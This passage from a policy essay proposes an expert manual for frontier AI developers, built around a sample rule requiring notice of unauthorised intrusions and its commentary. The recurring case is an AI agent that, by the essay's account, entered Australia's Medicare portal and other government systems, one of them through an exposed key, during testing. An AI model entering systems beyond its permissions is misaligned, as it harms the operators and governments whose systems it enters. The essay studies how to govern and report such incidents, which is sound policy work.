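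None of this ensures that the most important readers will pay attention. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, finds that governments more able to deploy the AI systems under discussion have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. An expert text needs no signatures, but it needs developers in the United States and China to find it useful. The study also notes that human rights norms grew partly because governments deliberately began with broad participation rather than deep commitments. That approach could suit countries such as Australia, which have few frontier developers of their own and many systems that other countries' agents might enter.

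### Plenty of law for states, little for companies

International rules are mostly general enough to cover new technology, as an article in Just Security argues, so experts could restate a good deal of law about how states use AI agents. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, applies the rules on sovereignty, intervention and due diligence to agents. It extends due diligence to harm to private companies and people abroad, and adds that human rights treaties require states to prevent abuses by third parties.

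International law does not bind companies the way it binds governments. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for and reduce the harm they cause, but the principles are voluntary. A manual that stated only existing international law would therefore cover governments' obligations at length and those of companies such as OpenAI only briefly.

Experts could fill some of the gap by restating what national laws have in common. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, did this for contracts in 1994. Its principles are not binding by themselves, but companies can write them into a contract, and arbitrators then apply them. For AI agents, the common ground includes a ban on unauthorised access to computers, which most countries have in some form.

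National laws give less guidance on what a developer should do after an accidental intrusion. Many countries require an organisation to report a breach of the personal data it holds. In the Medicare case, that duty would have fallen on the Australian agency if the agent had reached any personal data. The laws impose no matching duty on the intruder, presumably because legislators assumed that intruders were criminals who would not report themselves. A company that discovers its own agent inside a ministry's network is a new kind of intruder, and requiring it to report the intrusion would take a new rule.

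An accurate manual would have to label such a rule as good practice, as the Montreux Document does with its advice on private military companies. The manual would lose some authority as a result, because Michael Schmitt could tell governments that a Tallinn rule was already the law, while an expert on frontier AI would have to persuade companies some other way.

### What has been proposed so far

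Explicit proposals for a manual on frontier developers' conduct are hard to find. Several people have proposed similar manuals, but each proposal leaves out part of the subject.

On 16 September, eight days before Australia announced the Medicare breach, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings about AI show an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate it. Regulating AI in general is a larger task than writing a manual and would need governments, because lawyers can only describe duties, not impose them on companies. Koh's Oxford Process also plans to take up AI. If its AI statements resemble its earlier ones, they will list what existing law requires of states and will not cover OpenAI's own conduct.

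Two days later UNIDIR published the study by Lopez Conte on carrying the cyber norms for responsible state behaviour over to military AI. It looks for areas where the two fields converge, and for lessons on cooperation, accountability and building confidence between states. Because it concerns military AI, it would bear on an army's hacking agent but not on the model that entered the Medicare portal while answering a research question for a private company.

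Limiting norms to military AI is hard to justify. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) points out that armed forces often build on general-purpose models from companies that sell to both military and civilian customers, so a rule that covers only military use applies only after most design decisions have been made. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* concludes that governing AI in cyber operations does not clearly fit the UN's existing framework of threats, norms, law, confidence-building and capacity-building.

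The closest match in form is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory commentary. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate any real version. It addresses states and concerns the most extreme danger, so it is far from being designed for cases like an agent that copies spending statistics.

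Campaigners for "red lines", things that AI systems or developers must never do, also concentrate on extreme cases. More than 300 experts and 90 organisations have called on governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a later meeting, the Athens Roundtable, whose agenda built on that campaign and on an expert workshop about AI incidents. A red line could forbid a developer to release a model that escapes human control, but it would not tell the developer whom to contact after a smaller accident.

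The Partnership on AI makes the more modest proposal that the UN appoint a special rapporteur on AI and human rights to clarify how existing rules apply to agents. Unlike the Tallinn experts, the rapporteur would have an official mandate, but could say little about an intrusion that exposed nobody's personal data.

A non-binding text might also give governments an excuse to put off a binding one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on controlling the computing power used for AI, instead regards soft law as a transitional tool that builds momentum towards treaties. The cyber talks support the first view, because eleven years after the 2015 norms there is still no treaty on states' conduct in cyberspace. But the governments that resist a treaty would probably have resisted one even without the norms.

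### Pace, checking and independence

The first two editions of the Tallinn Manual each took about four years. Work on the third began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and was still unfinished in August 2026. Frontier AI would keep changing while experts drafted norms for it. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, wants standards as rigorous as those from ISO, the international standards body, but "in a much shorter timeline", according to a panel summary by eTrade for all, a UN-backed trade partnership.

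How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it says. A rule that applied above a certain amount of computing power or a certain score on a hacking test might be out of date before it was published, whereas a rule that developers must warn the victims of their agents would have read the same in 2021. Experts could put the figures in an annex and revise it every year. They could also publish rules one at a time, rather than all together as Tallinn Manual 2.0 did with its 154.

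Governments' cyber operations are almost impossible to check because states hide them. AI developers' conduct should be easier to check, since companies keep detailed records of what their agents do. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing past test runs, and an outside auditor with access to the same records could have found it too. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more broadly in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

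Auditors see only what the company lets them see, however. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations of its models will produce meaningful oversight. A manual could help by defining the access an evaluator needs before a company may call an evaluation independent. Otherwise, each company will define the term differently.

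Deciding who writes the rules is harder. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that society already relies heavily on frontier developers to discover and reduce the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to supervise those developers. Many of the people who know how agents escape from tests work for the companies whose tests went wrong. If they wrote the manual, they could set its standards at whatever their employers already do, but a group that didn't consult them might demand safeguards that don't work.

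The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN's scientific panel on AI have experts with no direct ties to industry or government and an open nomination process. A group writing a manual could adopt both and still let companies comment without a vote, as governments did with the Tallinn experts. The drafters of the EU's code of practice worked much like this. Governments have also been willing to help support independent writers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* has an advisory panel of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, while its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads the writing. That report assesses evidence about risks but contains no guidance on how developers should behave.

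### An illustration: one rule and its commentary

The following rule and commentary are invented. They show what a divided group might write about the problem that angered Australia most.

> **Rule.** A developer that learns its AI agent has entered a government's computer system without permission must notify that government within 72 hours.

**Entry.** All the experts agreed that an agent enters a system when it gets past one of the operator's controls and runs commands there. Most thought that using an exposed access key also counts, since finding a key does not give permission to use it. The group split evenly over whether an agent enters a system when it obtains non-public data by sending requests to a public tool. No expert regarded a failed attempt as entry, though three recommended giving notice anyway, because a government that detects the attempt may blame a hostile state.

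The majority would start the period when any employee has good reason to believe that an entry has happened. A minority would start it when the developer should have known, because the developer holds the records. The majority objected that the deadline could then pass before anybody knew about the entry. The minority replied that the majority's reading favours a developer that never checks its records.

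The experts took the 72-hour time limit for the first notice from the EU's data protection law, which gives organisations that long to report a personal data breach to the regulator. A few preferred 24 hours. The first notice may be incomplete, but the developer must correct it as soon as it learns more.

The developer must tell both the body that runs the system and the country's cyber emergency team. An email to a public mailbox is not enough on its own.

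**Security exceptions.** A developer may keep the technical details from the public until the operator has repaired the flaw, but not from the affected government. Most experts would also allow a short delay if the police ask for one in writing. The experts disagreed about AI agents working for an intelligence service. Half wanted to exempt them, because the law of state responsibility covers them and no service will announce its own spying. The other half feared that any company with a classified contract could claim the exception, and that the victim could never check the claim.

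A notice is not an admission of liability. The experts could not promise that prosecutors would ignore a notice, because only a legislature can make that promise.

The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. Whether that email was late depends on which reading of the rule applies.

| Reading of the rule | Notice due | How late the email was |
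|---|---|---|
| 24 hours from discovery | 12 August | 29 days |
| 72 hours from discovery | 14 August | 27 days |
| Five days from discovery, as in the EU code | 16 August | 25 days |
| 72 hours from the entry itself | 21 June | 81 days |

The choice between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline would have moved Australia's notice by only two days. When the period starts matters far more. On the majority's reading, OpenAI could have complied fully and Australia would still have waited 57 days after the break-in, mostly because nobody had checked the records. A notification rule therefore needs a companion rule on monitoring. On the minority's reading, the period would have started sometime between 18 June and 11 August, and a court would have to decide when a careful developer would have noticed the activity. OpenAI has made that easier to decide by saying that its current monitoring would have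 detected it.

Other parts of the commentary would have helped more than the deadline. OpenAI said it delayed to give a full account, but permission to send an incomplete notice would have removed that reason. Its email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. This turned out to be wrong, so the duty to correct would have applied. The national cyber security centre would have heard directly from OpenAI instead of from the agency five days after the email.

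Of the three other Australian bodies, Victoria's health department, where agents used an exposed key, would have received a notice under the majority's view. The experts were evenly divided on cases like that of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The health statistics institute, where the agents failed to get in, would have received no notice. The rule does not cover Hugging Face because it is a private company. A drafting group would have to explain why it would require notice to a ministry but not to a business.

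Existing law shows why the rule should depend on access rather than damage. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, and Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" there seems to mean physical objects, so an intrusion that breaks nothing may not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines stretch the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but that wording fits the theft of a model better than an intrusion by a model.

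### Giving the text some force

Whether the sample rule would have changed anything in 2026 depends on who its addressees are and who could hold them to it.

| Design | Addressee | Effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement of states' duties | Governments | Washington would have had to warn Canberra only once it knew |
| Code of good practice | Developers | OpenAI would have missed a published standard |
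| Clause in government contracts | Companies that sell to that government | Late notice would have breached a contract, if OpenAI had one with the clause |
| Condition of insurance | Insured developers | Late notice could have cost OpenAI its cover |
| Condition of a licence | Every developer the law covers | A regulator could have penalised OpenAI |

A restatement of states' duties would follow the Tallinn model most closely, and the experts revising that manual could write much of it. It could build on the duty to warn in *Corfu Channel*. A treaty precedent is the convention governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. But the United States does not accept due diligence as a general obligation in cyberspace. States also cannot pass on warnings they have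 not received, so this design would work only if national law first required companies to report to their own governments.

A code for developers reaches the people who know about the flaws. Companies can ignore it, but courts may take it into account. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American judges often look to customs and standards when they decide whether somebody took reasonable care, so a plaintiff could present the code to a jury as evidence. A lax code would not fully protect the industry either. In a 1932 case, an American court held a tugboat's owner liable for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that leaves a flaw unreported for a month can hardly plead that its competitors would have waited too, since reporting it by email costs almost nothing.

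A negligence claim still needs a loss that courts will compensate, and Australia's loss was mostly officials' time. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) proposes three changes to make companies liable for what their systems do. Without a change of this kind, insurance would add little to the sample rule, because insurers demand precautions only against losses they might have to pay for. Cyber insurers already require customers to report incidents to them promptly, so the same clause could also require customers to notify victims.

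At the other extreme, the losses may be too large to insure. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault, and it warns that some failures would cause losses larger than any insurer can cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks to industries that have faced this problem, such as nuclear power and vaccines, where the law combines liability with organised compensation. Insurance therefore suits mid-sized accidents best, such as an agent taking a hospital group offline for a week.

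Liability can also discourage a company from searching for problems. Ramakrishnan calls liability after the event inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse". The sample rule has the same fault on the majority's reading, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will discover more entries and so have more duties. A manual could reduce the problem by requiring developers to search their records as well as give notice.

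Governments could add the rule to their own purchasing contracts now, without legislation, which is how some of the Montreux practices spread. But they may not want to, since the American Defense Department penalised Anthropic in 2026 for keeping limits stricter than the law required. A duty to notify foreign governments would be even less welcome in a contract for offensive cyber work, so this approach suits health and tax departments better than armies.

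Licensing is the surest method but also the slowest, because a parliament has to legislate for it. By then, the manual's authors would have handed their text to officials, who might change it. Licensing would also require several countries to adopt similar rules. When regulators objected to sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, the company blocked them only where they were illegal, according to an article in Just Security, which attributes this to the lack of a coordinated international standard. A notification duty that existed only in Australia would similarly encourage companies to comply only there. An expert text could at least give parliaments common wording to copy.

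For these reasons, a two-part code looks more promising than a pure restatement or a licence scheme. One part would state what the law already requires of governments, and the other would set out good practice for developers in words that a court, purchasing office or insurer could adopt unchanged. The experts would not have to choose an enforcement method in advance.

### When competitors agree on limits

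Any text that developers help write, or jointly promise to follow, raises a question of competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to produce less is a classic violation. A joint promise to slow down, or not to train models above a certain size, looks similar.

Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that, in early September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were pressing for industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development, which they said could prevent a "race to the bottom".

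Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Agreements between producers about safety can also hold back improvements. In 1969 the US government accused the big car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop.

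An expert manual avoids much of the antitrust risk if the experts are independent and each company decides for itself whether to follow the text, because there is then no agreement between competitors. The risk also depends on what a rule requires. The sample rule doesn't restrict anyone's output or prices. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and warning a victim is even less likely to raise them. A limit on training would need much more care. Developers could ask the Justice Department for its view before adopting one, or governments could impose the limit by law, so that companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

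Congress could also exempt safety talks from antitrust law, but an exemption wide enough to cover talks about the pace of AI development could cover talks about prices and customers too. The largest developers would gain most from rules that their smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

How the group votes could therefore decide whether its work is lawful. In the 1980s an American maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited new members to a fire-safety association and had them vote to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the company could be liable under antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as regulation. Developers who recruited members to swing a frontier AI group's vote would take the same legal risk, so they have a selfish reason to prefer a process that takes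 comments but holds no vote.
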